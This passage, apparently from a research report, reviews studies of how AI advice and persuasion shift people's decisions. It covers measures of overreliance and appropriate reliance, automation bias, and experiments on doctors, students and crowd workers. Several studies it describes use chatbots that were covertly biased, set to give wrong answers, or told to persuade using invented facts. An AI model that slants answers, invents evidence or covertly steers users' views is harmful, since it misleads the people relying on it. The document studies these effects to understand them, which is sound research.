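| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, political views | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | 21.3 pence out of £1 | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |

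Changes that lasted for months suggest that people weren't simply telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for so long. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument about their 2026 results. The argument is weaker for the part of the change that faded, which could have been a real change of mind that wore off or an answer people never quite believed.

Whether the effect lasts matters more for some decisions than others. If the manager approves the kettle on the day she reads the analysis, the firm may be committed even if her enthusiasm fades within a month. But if she reads about a rival's plans in January and sets next year's budget in October, the immediate effect is a poor guide to whether the analysis will influence the budget. For decisions made long after the reading, she could add a third entry to her log, answering the same question again just before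 she acts.

### Analysis that people ask for

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the subject and told the AI to persuade, whereas the kettle manager chooses her own question and wants an answer. Her situation is still closer in some respects to the open conversation than to the covert arguments. The analysis addresses the exact decision she faces, she reads it shortly before deciding, and it's much longer than 54 words. It is also full of facts, which made AI models more persuasive in both sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But those models selected facts to support one side. A balanced analysis might change her mind less because it also gives her reasons to keep her view.

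Some evidence suggests that AI can change people's opinions even without instructions to persuade. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which summaries of historical events, of the kind that popular chatbots write in response to simple questions, influenced people's social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shifts were subtle and could occur even when the information was accurate and the question neutral. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research suggesting that ordinary conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views.

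Other researchers secretly bias the chatbot that people use to look for information. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans gave opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, used a chatbot to learn more, and then gave their opinions again. The researchers had told some of the chatbots to respond as, for example, a radical left Democrat. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that the biased chatbots significantly influenced people's opinions.

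The eight-week experiment included a similar test in its first four weeks. Paid participants discussed social media with an assistant that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable assistant made people's attitudes more positive than the balanced one did, and about 60 per cent of the difference remained three weeks later. This comparison isolates the effect of the slant. To measure the balanced assistant's own effect, a researcher would also need people who had no conversation about social media.

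In an experiment on requested analysis, the firm should measure how far each manager moves towards the recommendation in her own analysis. Experiments on persuasive chatbots can measure movement towards the side the chatbot is arguing for, but an honest analysis might favour one launch and oppose another, so the changes could cancel out in an average. For the control group, the firm can run the analyses but hide them until the managers have answered again. If managers who see their analyses move 10 points on average towards the recommendations, and the control group moves 2 points towards recommendations it hasn't seen, then seeing the analysis accounts for 8 of the 10 points.

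## Judging whether the change was warranted

Evidence that an analysis changed someone's answer doesn't show that it should have. In the firm's experiment, reading the analysis raised the switching rate by 18 percentage points, but the managers may have switched to right answers, wrong answers or a mixture. To judge whether the switches were warranted, a researcher needs to know the right answers and have a definition of appropriate reliance. Researchers use several definitions, and the same person can do well by one and badly by another.

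Suppose the kettle manager tests herself on 100 little-known products that other firms launched some years ago. For each product, she says whether it earned back its costs within two years, sees an AI model's yes-or-no answer, and answers again. A colleague who knows what happened then marks her answers. Her first answer and the model's answer are both right for 45 products. Only hers is right for 15, only the model's is right for 25, and both are wrong for the other 15. So her first answers are right for 60 products and the model's for 70.

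She and the model disagree about 40 products. She adopts the model's answer in 20 of the 25 disagreements where it is right and in 9 of the 15 where it is wrong. She keeps her answer when they agree, and ends up with 71 right answers.

### Eight combinations, three sets of labels

A user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis sort the ways of labelling these combinations into three views. The traditional view compares the final answer with the AI's correctness. The appropriateness view (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*) considers only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. The dominance view (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023, *AI Shall Have No Dominion*) labels all eight combinations by whether they help or harm.

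| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
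| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

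The word "overreliance" means different things in different columns. In the dominance view, someone who corrects a mistake by taking good advice shows "beneficial overreliance", which most readers would call good judgement. Comparing two studies' overreliance figures therefore requires first checking which rows each study counted.

### Comparing the final answer with the AI's

By the traditional count, the manager relies far too much on the model. The model was wrong about 30 products, and her final answer was also wrong for 24 of them, an overreliance rate of 80 per cent. The model was right about the other 70, and her final answer was wrong for only 5 of them, an underreliance rate of 7 per cent.

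But the model changed her answer from right to wrong in only 9 of those 24 cases. In the other 15, she had already given the same wrong answer. The traditional count combines both kinds of case, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as its main weakness. They add that it matters ethically whether an AI led someone to make a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

The traditional count is still the right one for measuring how well a person catches the model's errors, though it doesn't measure how much harm the AI's influence did. If the firm employs the manager to catch those errors, it needs to know that she missed 24 out of 30, whether or not she had made the same errors before seeing the model's advice. The count also works when people see the advice immediately and never record a first answer.

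### Counting only the disagreements

Schemmer and colleagues use two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all those in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her right answer, out of all those in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong. For the manager,

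relative AI reliance = 20 / 25 = 0.80

relative self-reliance = 6 / 15 = 0.40

It is better to report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately, because a change can improve one and worsen the other, and a single average could hide both effects. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this with explanations that showed people examples. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3 and 32.9 per cent higher than with explanations that listed the features behind a prediction, while relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent lower than with no explanation. Both ranges are wide.

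The two numbers also need to be read together, because someone who ignores all advice has a perfect relative self-reliance of 1 but no discrimination (the ability to tell when the AI is right). The manager's relative self-reliance of 0.40 means that she followed wrong advice 60 per cent of the time when she had been right. She followed right advice 80 per cent of the time when she had been wrong, and the gap between 80 and 60 suggests that she has some discrimination.

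Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's answer. Some participants also saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. Without highlighting, people who were wrong at first accepted right advice 30 per cent of the time (relative AI reliance), and people who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice 72 per cent of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore gave up right answers for wrong advice 28 per cent of the time, almost as often as they accepted right advice. This suggests that they rarely changed their answers, whatever the quality of the advice, although the researchers took the 72 per cent figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

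With highlighting, people accepted correct advice 39 per cent of the time and wrong advice 31 per cent of the time. The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline statistically significant, and the change in relative self-reliance could easily have been due to chance.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Neither group in their experiment did. The manager does, with 71 right answers against the model's 70, though a difference of one answer could easily be luck. Whether reliance counts as appropriate also depends on how good the AI is. Suppose there had been 35 products that only the model got right and 5 that only she got right, with everything else unchanged. If she followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, she would get 75 right answers and the model 80. Her reliance would then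 count as inappropriate, even though she had responded to advice in the same way.

Leaving out the cases where the person and the AI agree also has a drawback. Schultze and colleagues found that advice matching a person's own estimate can make her more confident. If the model's agreement discouraged the manager from checking some of the 15 answers they both got wrong, neither measure records that harm.

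### Technology dominance

Cabitza and colleagues define technological dominance as the influence an AI system can exert on human judgement and decisions. They divide it into a negative part, automation bias, and a positive part, which they call algorithm appreciation. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, developed the approach into a larger set of measures, some of which apply directly to the manager's 100 answers:

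- Dominance strength is the share of all answers that she changed after seeing advice, or 29 / 100 = 0.29.
- Dominance orientation is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by all changes. Here it is (20 − 9) / 29 = 0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- AI decision impact compares the odds of a right answer with and without the AI. It is (71 / 29) / (60 / 40) = 1.63, and a value above 1 means that the AI helped overall.
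- The automation bias measure compares the odds that she abandoned a right answer for wrong advice with the odds that she kept it. It is (9 / 91) / (6 / 94) = 1.55, so wrong advice misled her more often than she resisted it.

This approach shows the direction of the influence as well as its size. Campagner and colleagues applied it to 12 radiologists who looked for knee injuries in 120 scans with a simulated AI. The radiologists' final diagnoses agreed with the AI's 71 per cent of the time, but they changed only 6 per cent of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their own answer. The odds of an error were almost the same with the AI as without it, so the AI had very little influence despite the high agreement.

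Campagner and colleagues criticise the measures of relative reliance because they use only some of the cases, which makes them imprecise. That is a real problem. The manager's relative self-reliance rests on 15 cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.64. But their automation bias measure doesn't solve it. Although the formula includes all 100 cases, the only ones that show how she responds to wrong advice after a right first answer are the same 15. If the manager answered 900 more questions on which she and the model agreed, the measure would barely move, from 1.55 to 1.50. (The paper also states that a value of 1 corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 0. It corresponds to 0.5, where she is misled exactly as often as she resists.)

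They also propose a measure of appropriate reliance that includes cases where the person and the AI agree. It counts these as appropriate if the answer is right and the person becomes more confident, or if it is wrong and she becomes less confident. This captures influence that a record of answers would miss. But the manager's score could be anything from 26 to 86 per cent, depending on how her confidence changed in the 60 cases of agreement. Studies can use the measure only if they record confidence both before and after the AI's advice.

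*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for all eight combinations, so readers can calculate measures that the paper doesn't use. The researchers showed 259 doctors and medical students 21 images of children's eardrums, then showed them again in a different order with made-up AI advice that was right for 18 of them. The counts give a relative AI reliance of 0.51 and a relative self-reliance of 0.46. This means participants corrected a wrong answer after right advice (51 per cent) about as often as they abandoned a right answer after wrong advice (54 per cent). Their accuracy still rose, from 64 to 70 per cent by these counts (the paper's summary gives 75), because the advice was usually right. The three images with wrong advice were also harder, so participants may have been more willing to follow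 the advice on them.

In the same data, participants abandoned a right answer 9 per cent of the time even when the AI agreed with it. The advice can hardly have persuaded them to switch, so some of the people who seemed to be misled by wrong advice would probably have changed their answers anyway. The eight counts describe what happened before and after the advice, but a control group is still needed to show what the advice caused.

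### Separating how much from when

Two people can rely on an AI equally often and get very different results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They are always right if they override it only when it is wrong, but right just a third of the time if they override it only when it is right. Similarly, the manager's 29 switches could have left her with anything from 59 to 81 right answers, depending on which 29 she chose.

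Guo and colleagues use this fact in their decision-theoretic framework to separate two kinds of mistake: following the AI too often or too rarely, and following it in the wrong cases. They measure both against an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's first answer and the AI's, and chooses between them. The calculation requires four scores.

| Score | How the manager's cases produce it | Right answers |
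|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | Follow the model in the 25 disagreements where it is right and in no others: 45 + 25 + 15 | 85 |
| Best at her level of reliance | Follow it 29 times, in those 25 disagreements and 4 where it is wrong: 45 + 25 + 11 | 81 |
| Observed | What she actually did: 45 + 20 + 6 | 71 |
| Baseline | Always follow the model, the better of the two on its own | 70 |

The most that choosing between the two sets of answers could add to the baseline is 85 − 70 = 15. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of that:

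reliance loss = (85 − 81) / 15 = 4/15

discrimination loss = (81 − 71) / 15 = 10/15

She achieved the remaining 1/15 of the possible gain. She followed the model in 72.5 per cent of disagreements when the ideal was 62.5 per cent. Following it too often lost her only 4 correct answers, while following it in the wrong cases lost her 10. Helping her recognise which answers to doubt would therefore do more good than telling her to be more sceptical in general.

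The framework can also account for the cost of mistakes. The example gives one point for each right answer, but the firm could score the choices in pounds. Missing a successful kettle would cost it £100 and launching a failure would cost it £60, so the first error should count for more. If the person and the AI are equally good in a particular case, the framework records no loss for following either one.

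Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition ignores whether people reject wrong advice. The level of reliance alone does ignore this, but the discrimination loss includes those cases.

### What if right and wrong advice look the same?

The figure of 85 depends on the manager being able to tell right advice from wrong every time. In practice the two may look identical. The model might give equally convincing reasons for both, or a product's success might have depended on events nobody could foresee.

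Suppose she could not tell when the model was right. The model is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements, so she should follow it every time, which would give her 70 right answers. The ideal level of reliance is then 100 per cent, and following the model in 72.5 per cent of disagreements is underreliance. If she had chosen her 29 switches at random, she could have expected about 67 right answers. Her 71 suggests that she had some ability to tell when the model was right, although with only 40 disagreements it may have been luck.

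Now suppose the user has one useful clue, such as whether the model cites sales figures. The model is right in 18 of the 20 disagreements where it cites them, and in 7 of the other 20. The best policy is to follow it only when it cites figures.

| What she can tell | Best attainable | Ideal share of disagreements in which to follow the model | Her 72.5% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly when the model is right | 85 | 62.5% | Slightly too high |
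| Only whether it cites sales figures | 76 | 50% | Too high |
| Nothing | 70 | 100% | Too low |

With the clue about sales figures, her reliance loss would be 0.45 and her discrimination loss 0.38, so following the model too often would now be the larger problem, even though her behaviour hasn't changed. A researcher who reports either loss should therefore also state what information the ideal decision-maker is assumed to have.

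Guo and colleagues recognise this problem. When every case is different, as with long documents, they treat the best score possible with perfect knowledge as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and find the best policy for each group, as in the example of the sales figures. They used the upper bound in their main analyses and report that the lower bound supported the same conclusions.

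The framework also assumes that the final choice is between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't suit a manager who settles on a probability in between. It doesn't show whether she followed bad advice because she overrated the model or underrated herself. Guo and colleagues warn that an intervention meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

### Two experiments reconsidered

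Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People using the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but showing them explanations of the AI's answers brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much, because the explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

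The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. People outperformed both the AI and unaided people, and their reliance was appropriate by Schemmer and colleagues' definition, but they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the problem was instead that the AI was much better at the task than people were. Lai and Tan found that people performed better, and accepted more of the AI's predictions, as they received more information from it. But Guo and colleagues found that people would have done better still by always following the AI, whatever form of help they had received. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from considering people's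 own answers. The experiment could show which display brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but it was a poor test of whether people working with AI can outperform either one alone.

Telling people how accurate the AI was led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting the words behind its prediction, while the reliance loss was similar. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure gave people some information about when the AI was likely to be right, which the highlighted words did not.

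### What researchers usually measure, and on whom

Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review shows little agreement about these measures. From 729 results in two databases, they kept 22 papers that had tested people and used at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so some papers reported how often people accepted bad advice but not how often they rejected good advice. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance.

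Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Seven used simulated AI systems. About half listed giving people tasks outside their expertise as a limitation. These studies don't show how a manager would respond to advice about a market she knows. She may be better at recognising bad advice than a crowd worker judging a stranger's hotel review, or she may be more stubborn.

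The review also left out papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so researchers across the field probably know less about whether people's reliance was appropriate than these 22 papers suggest. Publishing the eight counts, as Hedman and colleagues did, would let readers calculate most of the rival measures.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue against the standard used so far, which counts advice as good if it turned out to be right. They call this outcome-graded reliance. A patient who sees the best doctor in the world has not chosen badly just because the treatment fails. Similarly, an AI may recommend approving two identical loan applications, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the AI was appropriate for the first application and inappropriate for the second, though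 nobody could have told them apart.

They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when she should expect it to do better than she would. If she is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time, she should follow it when she is unsure, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues' framework expresses this idea mathematically.

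The difficulty is deciding what the expectation should take into account. If the manager considers only past accuracy, she will always follow whichever of the two is better on average, so she can never outperform it. Fok and Weld suggest that she could also consider the particular case, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. She could also consider the recommendation itself, for example by accepting a cautious model's approvals and checking its refusals. Each approach sets a different standard for the same decision, so a critic should ask what she knew and what she could reasonably have found out.

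Responding perfectly to advice doesn't guarantee good results either. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who label images with help from an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right, and they label the image themselves when it is wrong. Avery is 80 per cent accurate alone and Blake 50 per cent, so with the AI they reach 82 and 55 per cent. They rely on the AI equally well, but a firm would rather employ Avery, who is more accurate.

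The manager can apply the strategy standard to the change in her belief about the kettle as well as to her choice. If a favourable result from the vague analysis raised her confidence that the kettle would succeed from 60 to 80 per cent, she moved too far, even if the kettle does succeed, because the result justified only 68. A favourable result from the sharp analysis would justify the rise to 80, although one in five such kettles will fail.

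This standard is especially useful for decisions whose outcomes nobody will see. If she drops the kettle because of the analysis, she will never find out whether it would have succeeded. A firm that judged her only by results would look at the products she launched and miss the good ones she dropped because of an AI model's analysis.

### Questions with no agreed right answer

Fok and Weld draw on research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who placed tasks on a scale from intellective to judgemental. In an intellective task, such as a mathematical puzzle, someone who has the right answer can demonstrate it to others. Judgemental tasks, such as matters of taste or value, have no answer that can be shown to be correct. A kitchen appliance firm can check its records to see whether a past product succeeded, but whether it should prefer steady profits to a risky expansion depends partly on what its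 owners want. Relative AI reliance can't be calculated for that choice because there is no right answer to count.

One solution is to let experts decide. In Hedman and colleagues' experiment, two general practitioners and an ear, nose and throat specialist agreed on the diagnosis for each image. They had clinical data and the results of a test for fluid behind the eardrum, while participants had only a photograph and a two-sentence description of the patient. An answer therefore counted as right if it matched the diagnosis of better-informed experts. This standard is reasonable for an ear infection but much less so for a corporate strategy on which experts disagree, because the result would depend on which experts the researchers picked.

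Ibrahim and colleagues broaden the definition for language models by asking whether people follow advice that is desirable or helpful. This covers more kinds of advice than correctness does, but somebody still has to decide what is desirable, and researchers should state whose aims they used. For example, the firm may want the manager to take fewer risks, while she may want to be credited with an exciting product.

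It often helps to assess the evidence and reasoning separately from the decision. The manager's colleagues may never agree on whether she was right to change her strategy, but they can check whether the sales figures that persuaded her were accurate and whether her conclusion follows from them. If she changed her mind because of an invented figure, the change was unwarranted even if many people would approve of the new strategy.

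Another standard is whether the person exercised their own judgement. *What is wrong with automation bias* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that automation bias is troubling because people defer to a system in a way that interferes with their autonomy and their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. This objection applies even if the system is right. It counts against a manager who still believes in a product but postpones it only because a model recommended the delay, even if the delay saves the firm money. People can still rely on advice under this standard, because they can use their own judgement to decide that an adviser deserves to be followed.

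## How often people follow wrong advice, from cockpit aids to chatbots

The share of wrong advice that people follow varies widely, even within one research project. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with an AI model. Those who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one 6 per cent of the time under one set of conditions and 96 per cent under another. A single figure therefore means little unless we also know how sure people were, whether they asked for the advice, and what they would have answered without it.

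### Automated aids in the cockpit

Aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias, the tendency of people to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. It leads them to miss problems the aid fails to report (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong recommendations (errors of commission).

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task to test whether people miss events that a computer fails to report and follow its wrong recommendations. Some participants monitored the instruments with a computer that reported events and recommended actions, while others monitored them alone. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the instruments were always right, so an attentive person could have caught every mistake. Participants with the computer responded to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared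 with 97 per cent for those without it. Participants with the computer also often followed its wrong recommendations, even when these contradicted the instruments and their training.

Complacency is a related problem, in which people check an automated system less often than they should. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the engines was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures.

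Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They argued that automation bias also depends partly on attention, since someone can look at an instrument that contradicts the aid without taking in the reading. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

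The kettle manager could make either kind of error. She makes an error of omission if the analysis leaves out a safety standard and she doesn't think to look for one, and an error of commission if it gives a wrong sales figure and she bases her order on it. Experiments with chatbots have mostly measured errors of commission, because it is easier to record whether people adopted a wrong answer than whether they overlooked something nobody mentioned.

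Lee and See's 2004 review explains why telling people to be more sceptical is not enough. They called trust well calibrated if it matches what a system can do, and they also asked how finely it distinguishes between levels of ability. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60 per cent of the time almost as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time distinguishes poorly. Lowering her trust in both would replace too much trust in the weaker system with too little in the stronger one. Trust also varies in how specific it is, and a manager may need to rely on a model's arithmetic while doubting its claims about rivals.

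### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on how people use a chatbot when solving reasoning puzzles. The puzzles were from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. The best-known example asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The correct answer is five cents, although ten cents comes to mind first.

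In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, while 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short, confident explanation. Those with access opened it for just over half the puzzles.

People working alone answered 45.8 per cent of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71.0 per cent correctly when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. Correct answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). These figures include puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot.

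Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, compared with 65.3 per cent for those working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not detectably less confident.

Some news reports about this research say that people followed wrong answers 73 per cent of the time, and others say 80 per cent. Both figures are in the paper. In the first experiment, people who opened the chatbot followed it 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 92.7 per cent when it was right. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 people, they followed 73.2 per cent of its wrong answers. They rejected the wrong answer and got the puzzle right in another 19.7 per cent of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in the remaining 7.1 per cent.

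Both figures count only the puzzles for which people opened the chatbot. In the first experiment, they opened it for 52.8 per cent of the puzzles on which it was set to be wrong. They followed it about 80 per cent of the times they opened it, or on about 42 per cent of those puzzles. Many would have made the same mistake without it, because it gave the answer that comes to mind first. If access made no difference when people left the chatbot closed, the 14-point loss came entirely from the puzzles for which they opened it. That works out at about 27 more errors per 100 consultations than if they had worked alone.

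This also helps explain why the rates are so much higher than in some of the studies of disagreement. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people had already committed to a different answer, and they adopted the AI's wrong answer in only 20 per cent of disagreements. Shaw and Nave's participants chose to ask the chatbot, perhaps often because they had no answer they were happy with, and the researchers counted them as following it even if they had been about to give the same answer.

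Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, by which they mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. However, the experiments recorded people's answers, not their reasoning, and someone might read an explanation carefully and still be fooled. Following the chatbot may also have been sensible, since nobody had told people that it would be wrong half the time, and anyone used to chatbots that solve such puzzles easily had good reason to expect the right answer. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", and Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) makes the same point about structured tasks in which AI is more accurate than people.

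### Time limits, rewards and feedback

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. It hardly changed how often people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers (72.3 per cent with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it).

In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2 compared with 87.6 per cent), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Since the same people got both the rewards and the feedback, the experiment can't show which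 mattered more.

The table compares accuracy in the first and third experiments. In the third, each person's score without AI comes from one randomly placed puzzle for which the chatbot was unavailable.

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

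With rewards and feedback, people resisted wrong advice more often, and accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong rose by about 15 points. But accuracy without the chatbot rose by about 22 points. Compared with no advice, wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points with rewards and feedback and by 12 points without them. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

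### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

In film trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the model was almost always wrong, and access to it made people much less accurate and less willing to say "I don't know". Across the experiments, people who were not paid for accuracy answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, their average rating was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

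The number of right answers fell, which means that some people gave up answers they knew or could have worked out. If AI had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong guesses, that number would have stayed the same. The table shows this for the experiment that reminded some people before every question that they would earn ten cents for a right answer, lose ten cents for a wrong one, and get nothing for declining. Each share of wrong answers is 100 minus the other two columns.

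| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, unpaid | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, paid | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, paid | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people with access to the model more cautious. They consulted it for 4.5 of the six questions on average instead of 5.3, declined more often and gave more right answers. But they still did far worse than people without AI. At ten cents a question, someone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing, while people without AI would have lost about 3 cents on average and people with it about 36 cents.

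The results were similar when the model's answer appeared automatically. Unpaid participants declined only 1 per cent of the questions, and paid participants declined 7 per cent. So a firm can't assume that the problem is limited to employees who choose to consult a model.

Although the experiments used questions that the model got wrong, participants may still have been sensible to rely on it, because they didn't know that its advice was usually wrong. Someone who has often had good answers from AI might reasonably expect another, though that is a weaker justification for being 76 per cent confident about a film she had never seen. The experiments also don't show how often people would say "I don't know" if the model were usually right. When the researchers put the same questions to three more capable models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

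### An adviser with a bad record

Jones and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI make a few mistakes protects people from being misled by it later. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5 in separate conversations. The researchers told the model to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer and allowed it to invent facts. For each student, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

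In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, they switched to the model's answer 95 per cent of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 61 per cent if it had been wrong in all four. In the second experiment, students never learned the correct answers, and they switched 90 per cent of the time if the model had always been right and 89 per cent if it had always been wrong.

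These rates are high partly because the students were unsure of their answers. The researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, although they calculated this from the students' stated confidence and had no control group that reconsidered without AI. The third experiment provides stronger evidence because, by the same calculation, fewer than 3 per cent would have switched by chance on its fifth question. This was the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with the model, while others saw only one line stating its answer.

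| | Model right in the first four rounds | Model wrong in the first four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Single line, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Single line, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference, and nearly half of the students abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of to follow the model. With feedback, a bad record cut that rate to about a fifth, but a good record made students more likely to follow the model when it was finally wrong. A conversation was also much more persuasive than a bare answer. These findings matter for the kettle manager, who gets several pages of argument and may wait two years to find out whether the argument was right.

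### Doctors given wrong advice

Students and online workers have little at stake in a puzzle and may know nothing about the subject. Experiments show that wrong advice also affects doctors, who have expertise and are used to questioning a diagnosis.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

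*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

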